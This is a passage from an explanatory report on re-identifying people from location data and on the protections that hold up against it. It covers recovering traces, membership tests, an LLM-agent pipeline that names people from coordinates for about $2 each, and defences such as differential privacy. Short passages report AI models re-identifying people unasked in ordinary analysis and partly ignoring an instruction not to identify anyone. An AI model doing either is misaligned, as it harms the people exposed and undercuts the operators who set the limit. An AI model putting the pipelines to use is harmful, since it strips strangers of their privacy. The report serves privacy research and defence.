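
and the cost is the distance from that prediction. This produces a separate set of traces for each day. To join day *A* to day *B*, the software compares how the two traces divide their time among masts:

*G* = *H*(*A* + *B*) − ½[*H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*)]

*H* is entropy, which is higher when time is spread more evenly over more masts, and *A* + *B* is the two days combined. Suppose each day is split equally between a home mast and a work mast, giving each day an entropy of 1 bit. If both days use the same two masts, the combined entropy is also 1 bit and *G* is 0, so the traces probably belong to the same person. If the two days share no masts, the combined entropy is 2 bits and *G* is 1.

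Xu and colleagues tested the method on counts they had made from real traces, so they could check the answers. It recovered the right mast 73% of the time for customers of a Chinese phone operator and 91% of the time for users of a mobile app. In both cases, more than 95% of the recovered traces could be singled out by their two most visited places.

Those accuracies are less impressive than they look. App users spent 76% of their time at their most visited mast, so a trace that stayed there would be about 76% accurate. The test data may also have favoured the method. The operator's customers had an average of 261 records for the 336 half-hours in a week, and the researchers filled the gaps by interpolating in a straight line. This creates movement at a constant speed, which is what the daytime step predicts. The researchers also report only about 50% accuracy for 100,000 users in a separate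 test of group size, which is hard to reconcile with 73% for an operator dataset of 100,000.

D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues rebuilt the attack and ran it on public data in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024). For a few dozen people in Beijing, the original method was at most 41% accurate. An improved version that also learned which places tended to follow one another reached 54%. For 197 taxis in Porto, the best result was 32%. D'Silva and colleagues call the original figures "over-exaggerated". But their test wasn't a fair comparison, because the groups were tiny, taxis don't follow commuters' schedules, and the Beijing traces had to be shifted in time to make them overlap.

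The attack also works only if the counts include the same people in every time slot, with nobody arriving, leaving or switching off their phone. Few real releases are likely to be that complete. Recovering traces from counts is possible under good conditions, but it is still unknown how well this would work on the counts companies publish.

An attacker would also struggle to tell which recovered traces were right. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by pairing each recovered trace with the most similar real one, which an attacker would not have. The U.S. Census Bureau had the same problem when it tried to reconstruct individual records from its published 2010 tables. According to *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), the Bureau could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for about 3.4 million especially exposed people. But an attacker without the confidential records could not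 tell which people these were or check the accuracy.

### Testing whether someone is in the counts

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular person is among those counted. If the counts cover patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, being included reveals the diagnosis. Researchers call this a membership test. They usually score it by AUC, the probability that the test rates counts that include the person higher than counts that don't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

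The test works because a person adds one to the count at every place and hour they visit. Suppose the attacker knows *v* of these visits, and an average of *λ* other people are present at each. Including the person raises the total count across these visits by *v*. If the other counts vary independently and at random, the total typically varies by about √(*vλ*), so the person's effect is √(*v*/*λ*) times the usual variation. For 100 visits, the effect is easy to detect with an average of 4 other people at each (5 times the usual variation) and easy to miss with 400 (half the usual variation).

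Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro ran the first such tests on location data in *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017). They used the 10,000 most active travel cards in a month of London transport records and counted the cards used at each station in each hour. In one version, the attacker knew the movements of 1,100 people, including the target, during the week in question. The attacker made hundreds of practice groups from them, half with the target and half without, and trained a classifier to detect whether the target was in a group. The best classifier's average AUC was 0.99 for groups of 10 and 0.83 for groups of 100. For groups of 1,000, the results were close to guessing.

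In another version, the attacker had past counts for the same groups and knew which groups included the target. The AUC reached 0.99 even for groups of 9,500, but the classifier may only have needed to recognize the group. When the groups changed, the average result for 1,000 people fell to about the level of guessing.

These tests require the movements of a thousand other people, which few attackers have. Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*. They used the published counts to estimate where people go, when they go out and how many visits they make, then generated artificial people with the same habits. Practice groups of these artificial people worked almost as well as groups of real people. For groups of 1,000, the AUC was at least 0.99 for both phone records from a Latin American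 city and Twitter posts from Milan.

Some of that success is possible without machine learning. If the target was at a mast at 3 p.m. and the published count for that mast and hour is zero, the target is not in the data. Zeros are common because the phone data had about 500 masts and 720 hours, or 360,000 counts for 1,000 people. About 99% of the counts above zero were five or lower. The result is therefore strong evidence that detailed tables for small groups are risky, but it may not apply to totals in the hundreds.

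An attacker who knew only a random tenth of the target's visits still achieved an AUC of 0.84 on the phone data, even though the researchers had added a little random noise to the counts and removed the lowest ones. The test was much less effective when the attacker knew the places but not the times.

Tests on noisy counts may also have understated the risk. Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, found that a classifier commonly used in such tests had learned little more than to add up the counts for the target's visits. With one common type of noise, judging each count separately and then combining the judgements works better.

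### Why regular movement is hard to hide

Apart from the dot maps, all these attacks rely on people moving in regular ways. Pyrgelis and colleagues ran the same tests on San Francisco taxis, whose routes are irregular because they change with the passengers. When the attacker knew the groups' past counts, the AUC was about 0.99 for groups of 1,000 London commuters but at most 0.57 for groups of 500 taxis.

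Regularity also explains an odd result from Xu and colleagues. When they merged masts into districts of about 100 masts each, the accuracy of the recovered traces rose from 73% to 89%, because someone's next district is easier to predict than their next mast. But merging also reduced the share of traces that could be singled out by their top two places, from 95% to 62%.

People usually want the data for these same patterns. A transport planner uses counts to learn where people are at different times of day, and Guan and colleagues needed that information to create their artificial people. They warn that distorting the counts enough to hide this information may also make them useless to the planner.

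## From an unnamed trace to a named person

The attacks described so far single out a trace or restore its places and dates, but they do not reveal its owner's name. To find the name, an attacker usually starts with the owner's home.

### Krumm's 172 drivers

*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) reports an early test of the whole process on real data. Krumm, a researcher at Microsoft, lent GPS receivers to colleagues and their adult relatives, who kept them on their dashboards for at least two weeks. Each receiver typically logged a position every six seconds while the car was moving. The 172 drivers had given their names and home addresses, so Krumm could check every answer.

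A program first estimated where each driver lived, using four alternative rules. The first took the median position of each day's last stop before 3 a.m. The second gave each position more weight the longer the car stayed there, and the third looked for the largest cluster of stops. These three typically missed the true home by 61 to 67 metres. The fourth used the times when drivers tended to be at home, estimated from the data, and typically missed by 2.4 km.

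The program then looked up the guessed position in a free online phone directory and took the nearest listing. Two of the rules each led to the right name for 9 of the 172 drivers, or about 5%. The last-stop rule led to 8 correct names and the fourth rule to 2.

The number was low for several reasons. An error of 61 metres can span several houses in a suburb, and some drivers may have parked away from home. The address software added further error because it estimated house numbers by spacing them evenly between street corners. Even after Krumm adjusted for gaps in the recordings, the software assigned only 1.2% of positions to the driver's own address.

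The directory was also poor. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, it listed the right name for only 33%, a different name for 11%, and nothing for 43%. The other 13% lived in buildings with several homes. Even if the rules had found every home, the directory would have correctly named only about 57 drivers, and the best rules found about a sixth of those.

Krumm also noted that an attacker might be unable to tell the right names from the wrong ones. A list that is 5% correct is of little use to someone who can't check it, so a better attack would need a way to detect when the evidence is too weak.

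### Linking traces to known users

An attacker who already has labelled traces of some people does not need a directory to identify them. In trajectory-user linking, a model learns how each known user moves, then assigns new, unlabelled traces to the users most likely to have made them. For example, a gym app with records of its members' past movements could try to identify those members in a file of unnamed traces.

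Older methods compared traces directly, which is slow for large files. *Scalable Trajectory-User Linking with Dual-Stream Representation Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a model that turns each trace into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. During training, the software moves embeddings from the same user closer together and those from different users further apart. It also hides some locations at random so that the model learns to cope with gaps.

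The average embedding of a user's known traces, *u*ᵢ, then represents that user. If *y* is the embedding of a new trace, the software picks the user *i* with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(*y*, *u*ᵢ) = (*y* · *u*ᵢ) ÷ (|*y*| |*u*ᵢ|)

Most earlier neural networks handled no more than a few hundred users. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on check-ins from up to 10,000 people in the United States. But the search is closed-set, so the software assigns every trace to a known user, even when someone else made it.

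Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, studied a related problem in which the attacker has no labelled traces. Some publishers of cycling and other trip data remove even the code that links one person's trips. Ströbl and Kapp tried to regroup such trips by person, using hand-written rules instead of a trained model. The trips in each group probably belong to one person, whose name is still unknown.

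The program first joins two trips if one starts soon after the other ends, and near the same place, and no other trip could fit. It then looks for likely homes, which are places where trips start in the morning or end in the evening, and groups the trips that share one. Finally, it merges groups that have unusual places in common. This can connect someone's trips from their own home with those from a partner's home.

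They tested it on 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin and 5,101 trips by 73 people in Beijing. The attacker knew four random points from a person's trips and collected every group containing them. The researchers scored the result by precision, the share of collected trips that were really that person's, and recall, the share of the person's trips that the attacker collected. The F-score combines the two:

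*F* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The median F-score was 0.72 in Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing. For the most exposed quarter of people in Berlin, the attacker recovered 86% of their trips, and 4% of the collected trips belonged to someone else. In Beijing, the figures were 66% and 23%. People who went to places few others visited tended to be easier to trace, but the number of trips they had recorded made no clear difference.

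The Berlin score depends partly on what the attacker already knew. Four points can lie on four different trips, and the average participant in Berlin had only 16 trips. In Beijing the average was 70, so four points covered a much smaller share of a person's trips. The home rule also skips any 200-metre square where another trip starts or ends at about the same time. That works for 74 people scattered across Berlin, but would probably fail in a file covering most of the city. Still, removing the codes gave some people in these small files very little protection.

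### From coordinates to a name with AI agents

In June 2026, Thees and colleagues tested their argument that human effort was the main protection for people in location files. They gave a set of LLM agents the kind of job Krumm had automated with fixed rules. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 without human help, used only public sources, and did not contact anyone or create fake profiles.

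The system starts by finding the anchors. It divides the map into squares about 100 metres across, picks the one with the most recorded positions, and finds the busiest spot, about 10 metres across, within it. The times of the visits show which anchor is probably home and which is probably work.

Next, the system looks up an address for each anchor, using several slightly different estimates of its position. If the estimates lead to different buildings, it keeps each building as a candidate. For the work anchor, it also lists nearby organizations that might employ the person.

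The system then checks in a Swiss federal register whether the building's address could lead to one person. If the building is a single-family house, the search for a name can continue. For a small building with several homes, the system normally names at most a household, unless later evidence is unusually strong. If it is a large block of flats, the search can end there.

If the search continues, one agent ranks candidates by how well public records connect them to both the home and the workplace. Another looks for independent evidence about the leading candidate. For phone 4471, this might be a local news article that mentions the candidate's job at the school.

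Between stages, the system checks the evidence and stops if it is too weak. Later stages can add to the anchors and addresses but can't change them. Without this rule, an agent that found a promising candidate might change the home address to one a few doors down to make the person fit. The system also keeps a list of unresolved doubts and includes it with the final answer.

The researchers tested the system on 43 consenting participants in Switzerland. They searched the web themselves to decide which participants could be named from public information, and compared the system's answers with the participants' real names and addresses.

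| What public information allowed | System named one person | System narrowed it to a household | System made no identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Naming only the household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The system correctly named 18 people, which is 72% of the 25 who could be named and 42% of all participants. It gave one other name, which was wrong because it had matched the person to the wrong home address. An average attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 in model fees.

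It came close in several of the seven cases it missed. In two it found the right household, which was enough to reveal the person's surname. In two others it found the right name but rejected it, because it couldn't confirm the workplace or because the home seemed to be in a building with several flats. A less cautious attacker might have accepted those names, and probably more wrong ones too.

### How much the result proves

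The researchers simulated the traces by generating three weeks of positions around each participant's real home and, if they had one, workplace, then adding measurement errors, gaps and invented leisure stops. They had examined a real broker's file to make the traces look realistic, but did not match its statistics. Finding the right building was therefore probably easier than it would be with real data, where a phone's errors may consistently place it at the house next door.

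Real traces can also contain more clues. The invented leisure stops could only mislead the system, but a real trace might show someone at choir rehearsal every Tuesday evening, and the choir might publish its members' names. The study doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited people who were easy to reach. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 58% for the success rate (18 of 43 attempts) and from about 74% to nearly 100% for the share of names that were correct (18 of 19). About half the participants lived in single-household buildings, 32 had LinkedIn profiles, and 33 appeared by name on company websites. People who live in large blocks and have no public job would be harder to name. The Swiss building register also helped, and some countries may have nothing as detailed.

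The 42% isn't directly comparable with Krumm's 5%, because much more had changed than the use of agents. Address databases had improved, and many employers now publish staff lists. Krumm also used real recordings and didn't look for workplaces. A conventional program with access to the 2026 sources might have done much better than Krumm's, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't time a human analyst, so the study can't show how much labour the agents save.

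The researchers ran each case only once. Agents may take different steps each time, so the same system might name somewhat different people on a second run. Other models might refuse or complete the task more often, depending on their safeguards. Nobody appears to have published a replication on movement traces as of early December 2026.

### What a million attempts would cost

At $2.24 each, a million attempts would cost $2.24 million. They would take about 32 years run one after another, or 12 days with a thousand running at once. Each correct name costs more than $2.24 because the attacker also pays for failed attempts. In the study, 43 attempts produced 18 correct names, so each correct name cost about $5.35.

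The price and success rate might not hold at that scale. The researchers finished all 43 cases in a day, running four at a time. A million cases would require many millions of visits to directories and registers, some of which limit automated access. The model's provider might also notice and close the account. Avoiding these obstacles would add costs that the $2.24 doesn't include.

Wrong names could also become a bigger problem. More than half the study's participants could be named from public information, but that share might be much smaller in a broker's file. If it were 10% and the system still named 72% of those people, a million attempts would produce 72,000 correct names. In the study, the system also gave a name in 1 of the 18 cases where public information couldn't identify one person. At that rate, the other 900,000 attempts would produce 50,000 wrong names, and only 59% of all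 the names would be right. This estimate relies on a single error, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but the study's 95% precision can't be assumed to hold for a different population.

Few attackers need to identify a million people, though. Identifying the owners of 300 phones recorded at a protest would cost about $670, and the attacker could check the results by hand. The low price matters most for groups of this size, which would once have taken an analyst weeks or months to identify but are small enough to avoid many of the obstacles to mass identification.

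### What agents can learn from text

Researchers have tested AI agents more often on identifying people from their writing than from their movements. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from the profiles and asked the agent who the users were. It correctly named 226 (67%) and gave wrong names for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms, since they had never tried to hide.

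Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) selected 24 in which scientists discussed published work and matched 6 of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. It used a fairly small model, but much of the drop probably comes from including people who had said little that could identify them. The 42% in the Swiss study could fall for the same reason if someone tried the method on a broker's entire file.

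Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew the correct answer in every case. The five best of their 15 set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware without the developer seeing how they use them. Thees and colleagues had suggested that attackers might eventually do this with location data.

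An instruction not to identify anyone lowered average accuracy from 75% to 22% on a subset of interviews that at least one model had already identified. The instruction stopped two set-ups completely, but a few others did about as well as before. When the models withheld a name, it had still appeared in their searches 37% of the time. An attacker running an open-weight model could also leave out the instruction.

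AI agents may match people without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one with identities, in which only one person appeared in both. In 20 of the pairs, the useful clues were times and places, such as when someone entered a restricted area. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 pairs and GPT-5 in 5. When the user asked for the match, Claude 4.5 found it in 17 pairs and GPT-5 in 18. Each table had only ten records, so these results are weak evidence about files with millions of traces. They do suggest that a company analyst using such a model could re-identify someone by accident.

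Ko and colleagues also compared agents with an older method designed to re-identify people in a set of Netflix film ratings. Given two slightly altered ratings and 1,000 anonymous users, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. They also tested an agent on 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, chosen for their repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent found 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

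Text can help identify the person behind a location trace even if it never mentions an address. Someone who posts that their train is stuck outside Leeds, or that they are about to run a particular race, has revealed a place and a time. If an AI agent can work out who owns the account, an attacker can search a file of unnamed traces for one that matches the places and times in that person's posts.

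### What models can learn from photographs

Photographs can supply location points in the same way, and many people post them under their own names. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California, including selfies and pictures of homes, and asked AI models where each one was taken. They compared the answers with those of 268 people who could search the internet but had little experience locating photographs.

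GPT-5 placed 17.4% of the photographs within 564 metres of where they were taken, the distance that California law uses to define a precise location. The people placed 6.0% within that distance. GPT-5's median error was 4.35 km, compared with 37.22 km for the people, but it gave a usable answer for only 78% of the photographs. The models used clues such as building styles, plants, street signs and rubbish bins, so hiding a house number may not be enough to conceal the location.

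Newer work suggests that general-purpose models have overtaken specialized ones at locating photographs. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that common tests had overstated the accuracy of specialized systems, because many test photographs came from people whose other pictures were in the systems' reference data. A system could recognize a photographer's camera or habits instead of the place. When no photographer appeared in both the test and the reference data, one leading system's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73% to 47%, and two general models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, moved into first and second place.

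However, knowing the country does little to narrow down a location trace. Mukherjee and Trivedi (2026) found in *GeoAgent* that current models do well at identifying countries and continents but poorly at telling regions apart. The models were more accurate when they could move around in Google's Street View images than when they had only a single picture.

A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers about one square kilometre. Five points of roughly that precision, with the hour known, were enough to single out most people in the Shanghai phone records. At GPT-5's success rate, an attacker would need about 30 photographs to get five locations that precise, and wouldn't know which five they were. People often post photographs hours or days after taking them, so the times may also be wrong. The attacker would have to look for a trace that fits several of the guesses and ignore the rest, which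 makes a false match more likely in a large file.

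## Which protections for location data hold

A protection for location data can change positions on the phone before an app or service receives them, or change the collected data before a company shares it. Primault and colleagues organize the field around this difference, which also determines which attackers a protection can stop. Changes on the phone can keep the service itself from learning where someone is, while changing the data before sharing limits only what later recipients can learn, because the company still has the original data.

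### Hiding in a group

K-anonymity makes each person look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to do this for a single request, such as a search for nearby restaurants. The phone can send *k* − 1 dummy locations along with the real one and keep only the answer it needs. Or it can use cloaking, which replaces the exact position with an area containing *k* possible positions.

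Dummy locations work only if they look as likely as the real one. An attacker can discard a dummy that lies in a reservoir, or that the person could have reached only by driving at 400 km/h. Cloaking can also fail even when the attacker can't single anyone out. If the whole cloaked area is a hospital campus, the attacker still learns that everyone in it is at a hospital.

Long traces defeat both methods because each new report rules out more people. Suppose cloaking always hides a phone among 49 others, and a fifth of the others in each group are also in the next. Then 49 other phones match the trace after the first report, about ten after the second, about two after the third, and probably none after the fourth. The attacker only needs to know that the reports come from the same phone, which a login or an advertising identifier would reveal.

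A publisher could try to make entire traces alike, so that at least *k* people share each one, but this would probably destroy much of the data. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* found that in YJMob100K, the file of 100,000 people around Nagoya, about 88% of users share their home and work cells with at most four others. Even a *k* of 6 would therefore mean altering or deleting data on about 88,000 people just to make those two places in each trace alike.

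K-anonymity can still stop an attacker who sees one request and knows little else. Better models weaken it, since software that has learned how people move can recognize implausible dummies. K-anonymity also makes phones handle more data. With *k* = 50, a phone using dummies sends 50 searches for every one it needs, and a phone using cloaking gets results for a much larger area.

### Adding noise to one location

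Differential privacy doesn't depend on guesses about what an attacker knows. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are datasets that differ only in one person's data, a randomized program *K* must satisfy

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for every set of outputs *S*. A smaller *ε* means stronger protection, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. In central differential privacy, a company holds the true data and adds noise to what it publishes. In local differential privacy, each phone adds noise before sending anything, so its owner doesn't have to trust the company.

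For a single position, the ordinary definition is too strict. A phone in Leeds and a phone in London would have to send almost the same reports, and neither owner could find a restaurant. Andrés and colleagues therefore proposed geo-indistinguishability, in which protection weakens with distance. For any two true positions *x*₁ and *x*₂ and any reported position *y*,

Pr(*y* | *x*₁) ≤ *e*^(*ε* *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂)) × Pr(*y* | *x*₂)

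where *d* is the distance between the two positions. The usual way to achieve this is the planar Laplace mechanism. The phone picks a random direction and a random distance, then reports the point it lands on. The probability density of landing at *y* is

*D*(*y*) = (*ε*² / 2π) × *e*^(−*ε* *d*(*x*, *y*))

With *ε* = ln 4 per 200 metres, or about 0.0069 per metre, no report can be more than 4 times as likely from one house as from another 200 metres away. At 400 metres the limit is 16 times, and at 2 km it is about a million, so the service can still tell which part of town the phone is in. The reported location is on average 2/*ε*, or about 289 metres, from the true one, and one report in twenty is more than about 680 metres away.

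It is hard to judge from these ratios whether the protection is any good. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, converted them into an attacker's error rate. If an attacker knows that someone is at one of two equally likely places, the chance of a wrong guess is at least

1 / (1 + *e*^(*ε* *d*))

With *ε* = ln 4 per 200 metres, an attacker trying to distinguish between two places 200 metres apart is right 80% of the time in the worst case. Lowering that to 60% would require moving reported locations by an average of about 1 km, and one report in twenty would be more than 2.3 km from the true location. Such reports are accurate enough for a weather forecast but not for finding a café.

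Moving each noisy point to a nearby popular place reduced the average displacement by 37% to 47% in a test on check-ins from the social network Gowalla, but it reduces the largest displacements much less. Oya and colleagues also found that, for the same average displacement, ordinary Gaussian noise confuses the attacker more on average than planar Laplace noise does. Planar Laplace noise is the better choice only for someone who wants a guaranteed minimum of protection.

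### What happens after a hundred reports

Suppose phone 4471 reports its position from home 100 times, with fresh noise each time. A single report is typically off by about 250 metres on each axis (the standard deviation, √3/*ε*), but the errors point in different directions and largely cancel out. Averaging the 100 reports divides the error by √100, to about 25 metres on each axis. The average is typically about 30 metres from the house, closer than Krumm's best rule got using recordings with no added noise.

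The privacy guarantee weakens with each report because privacy budgets add up. One hundred reports at ln 4 per 200 metres have a total budget of 100 × ln 4 per 200 metres. For the two houses 200 metres apart, the limit on the ratio rises from 4 to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, which gives no protection. To keep the total at ln 4 per 200 metres, each report could use only a hundredth of that budget, and the average displacement would be about 29 km.

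Better AI models barely help an attacker remove this kind of noise from a single place. Even the best possible way of combining the 100 reports would only reduce the error from about 25 metres to about 20. Models help more with whole traces, because each position helps predict the next. *SoK* (Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2024), a review of protections for location traces, describes a neural network that trains on pairs of noisy and real traces. It learns to remove the zigzags that noise creates, which moves the noisy traces closer to the real ones. This doesn't break the guarantee, which covers only single locations and not the whole trace.

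A phone could avoid the averaging problem by reusing one noisy point for home, but that fixed point would help link the phone's records. Another method predicts the next position from earlier reports, uses a little of the privacy budget to check whether the prediction is close, and adds fresh noise only when it isn't. This uses up the budget more slowly, but the 2024 review found that long traces still lose much of their accuracy.

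Geo-indistinguishability protects location data from a service that receives occasional requests from different places, but not from one that receives a position every few minutes for months.

### Three tests on YJMob100K

The researchers who restored the places and dates in YJMob100K then tested whether stronger protection would have helped.

| Protection | Setting | What an attacker could still find | Usefulness of the data |
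|---|---|---|---|
| Geo-indistinguishability | 1 km radius | Nagoya was still the best match, and home estimates became only somewhat less accurate | No separate measure |
| Randomized response | *ε* of 2 or less | Far fewer homes and workplaces | Severely distorted population maps |
| Randomized response | *ε* of 6 or more | Homes and workplaces at close to the original rate | Mostly accurate population maps |
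| Spatial de-structuring | Cells shuffled separately for each user | Nagoya was still the best match, but home and work estimates were far off | Almost none |

The first result is hard to compare with the worked example because the paper gives a radius without saying how much protection applies within it. Still, Nagoya predictably remained recognizable, because noise of a kilometre or so hardly changes a comparison between blocks 20 km wide.

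Randomized response is a form of local differential privacy for a fixed list of *k* answers, in this case grid cells. The phone sends the true cell with probability

*p* = *e*^*ε* / (*e*^*ε* + *k* − 1)

and otherwise sends one of the other cells at random. If all 40,000 cells in the grid are possible answers, the phone sends the true one about once in 5,400 reports when *ε* is 2, and about once in 100 when *ε* is 6.

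One true report in 100 can be enough to reveal a home, because true night-time reports repeat the same cell while false ones scatter across the whole grid. In 500 night-time reports at *ε* = 6, the home cell would appear about five times, and no other cell would be likely to appear more than twice. At *ε* = 2, the home cell would probably not appear at all. This is probably why the attack worked at *ε* = 6 and failed at *ε* = 2.

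Analysts can correct population totals for the known rate of false reports, but at low *ε* so few reports are true that the correction mostly magnifies random error. The researchers found no setting that both hid people's anchors and kept the population map accurate.

Spatial de-structuring is a deliberately extreme method that shuffles the grid cells separately for each user, so adjacent cells no longer correspond to neighbouring places. The correlation with Nagoya's population fell from nearly 1 to 0.4, though it was still more than 0.1 higher than for any other city. The researchers conclude that some of the city's pattern survived. But they compared only 25 large blocks with ten cities, so a best correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. The test is stronger evidence that shuffling ruins the data than that it fails to hide the city.

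### Noisy counts

Noise distorts counts much less, because each count covers many people. Suppose a company publishes how many phones were in each district in each hour and wants to protect everything a person does in a day. If it counts each phone in one district per hour, a person can change 24 counts by one each. The standard method adds Laplace noise with a scale of 24/*ε*, so at *ε* = 1 the average error in each count is 24 phones.

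That error hardly matters for a district with 5,000 phones, but it makes the count worthless for a mast with three phones at 2 a.m. The attacks on aggregates relied on such small counts. The loss of accuracy depends on how finely the company divides the data. In a table as sparse as the Latin American one described earlier, this much noise would obscure nearly every count.

Google used central differential privacy for its Community Mobility Reports, which it published from 2020 to 2022. The reports showed how visits to places such as workplaces, parks and shops had changed since before the COVID-19 pandemic. The privacy budget was *ε* = 2.64 per user per day, so including one user's data for one day could make any published result at most about 14 times as likely.

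The guarantee therefore covered all of a person's visits in one day, but not their movements over many days. Over 30 days of the same commute, the daily privacy budgets add up to about 79, which makes the formal limit meaningless. The real risk was probably far lower, because the reports gave only percentage changes for whole regions. They could show a health official that commuting had halved in a county, but they were too coarse for redesigning a bus route.

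A value of *ε* means little unless we know what unit of data it protects. Buchholz and colleagues distinguish guarantees for one location, for a window of several locations, for one trace, and for everything a person contributed. If a guarantee of *ε* covers one trace, someone with *m* traces in the data has a weaker guarantee of *mε*.

Published proofs can also be wrong. The 2024 review lists several methods that add noise only to routes that occur in the data and leave every other route at zero. If only one person ever travels from 4471's house to a particular clinic, any nonzero count for that route in the release shows that somebody took it. A correct method has to be able to output routes that nobody took.

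When a company correctly adds noise to the location counts it publishes, someone who has only those counts can't use them to re-identify people, even with a better AI model. The noise doesn't protect against the company's own staff, or against anyone who steals or demands the raw data.

### Synthetic traces

Some researchers have tried to keep the detail of individual traces by generating artificial ones. A generative model learns from real traces and produces new ones that should have the same patterns without belonging to anyone. Real data can still leak into the artificial traces if the model memorizes traces from its training or uses real traces as a starting point when it generates new ones.

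LSTM-TrajGAN, a widely copied model, does the second. It mixes random noise into a real trace and outputs an altered version. Buchholz and colleagues found that with longer training, it learned to ignore the noise. Its outputs were on average more than 800 metres from the inputs after the recommended training, but only 183 metres away after ten times as much, which took about 25 minutes.

The developers of one method for altering location traces tested its privacy with software that links traces to known users. The software, trained only on real traces, was right 94% of the time on real traces and 46% of the time on altered ones. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, trained the software on altered traces instead, as an attacker could, and its accuracy on other altered traces rose to 76%.

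They also built a membership test for the traces the model altered. The attacker trains a copy of the model on similar data and learns how close an altered trace usually lies to its original. If the target's trace is at least that close to any trace in the released file, the attacker concludes that the target was included.

The test was right 88% of the time on check-ins from New York using places alone, and 98.5% when it also used details such as the type of venue. The attacker did not need other people's real traces to set the threshold, because the released file was enough. An attacker who knew only a quarter of the target's visits was still right 84% of the time. The data covered 193 people, so the figures could be lower in a larger crowd, where more traces lie close together.

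A month later, the same model, LSTM-TrajGAN, appeared to pass a membership test. In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked four models with full access to their inner workings. The attack on LSTM-TrajGAN had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, as did the attacks on two diffusion models, which generate traces by gradually removing noise. Only MoveSim leaked membership information, with an AUC of 0.70.

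The two results don't conflict, because the tests were for different leaks. Bouras and colleagues tested whether the model had memorized its training data, while Cherigui and colleagues tested whether its output revealed its input. Bouras and colleagues also relied on the model's discriminator, the component trained to tell real traces from artificial ones. The 2024 review had found that this component has little influence on LSTM-TrajGAN's output, so a score of 0.50 shows only that one attack failed. Bouras and colleagues found no privacy tests in the papers they examined on diffusion models and variational autoencoders, another common type of model.

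Synthetic traces can also be much less useful than real ones. In Cherigui and colleagues' tests on Geolife, a set of GPS traces from Beijing, software predicted people's next location with 51% accuracy from real traces, 13% from LSTM-TrajGAN's synthetic traces, and 5% from a diffusion model's.

Developers can give a model a formal privacy guarantee by training it with differential privacy. The standard method limits how much each trace can change the model at each training step, then adds noise to the change. In *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) measured how much this degrades the generated traces at *ε* = 10 per trace. With about 1.56 million taxi trips from Porto, the best models still reproduced the rough distribution of traffic but not the road network. With 69,504 trips from Geolife, the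 output was largely unusable.

A diffusion model gave the most realistic traces in Porto without differential privacy. When Buchholz and colleagues added it, a generative adversarial network that had done poorly before performed best on both datasets. They couldn't fully explain the change, so better private models may still be possible.

Even that guarantee was weak. At *ε* = 10, including a trace can make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely. The guarantee also covers only one trip, while the 182 people in Geolife contributed about 380 trips each on average. Adding up the budgets for all those trips gives an *ε* of about 3,800 per person. Protection in practice may be much better than these worst-case figures, but experiments would have to show that, because the proof does not.

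Synthetic traces are most defensible when they only need to show roughly where people go, and when the model generates them from pure noise and was trained with differential privacy on a very large dataset. These conditions should prevent most attempts to find one person's trip in the training data. Without the formal guarantee of differential privacy, a better attack model could undo the protection after publication, when the publisher can no longer withdraw the file.

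### Sharing answers instead of files

A company can also keep the traces and let outsiders ask questions about them. A researcher might submit a program that counts journeys between two districts, and the company would run it and return the totals. The researcher never holds a file that someone could later search with AI agents.

Totals can still expose people if the researcher can compare them. Suppose one query shows that 31 phones were at a clinic on a certain day. The same query, leaving out phones that stay near 4471's house overnight, returns 30. Both totals meet a rule against reporting groups smaller than ten, but the difference between them is one person.

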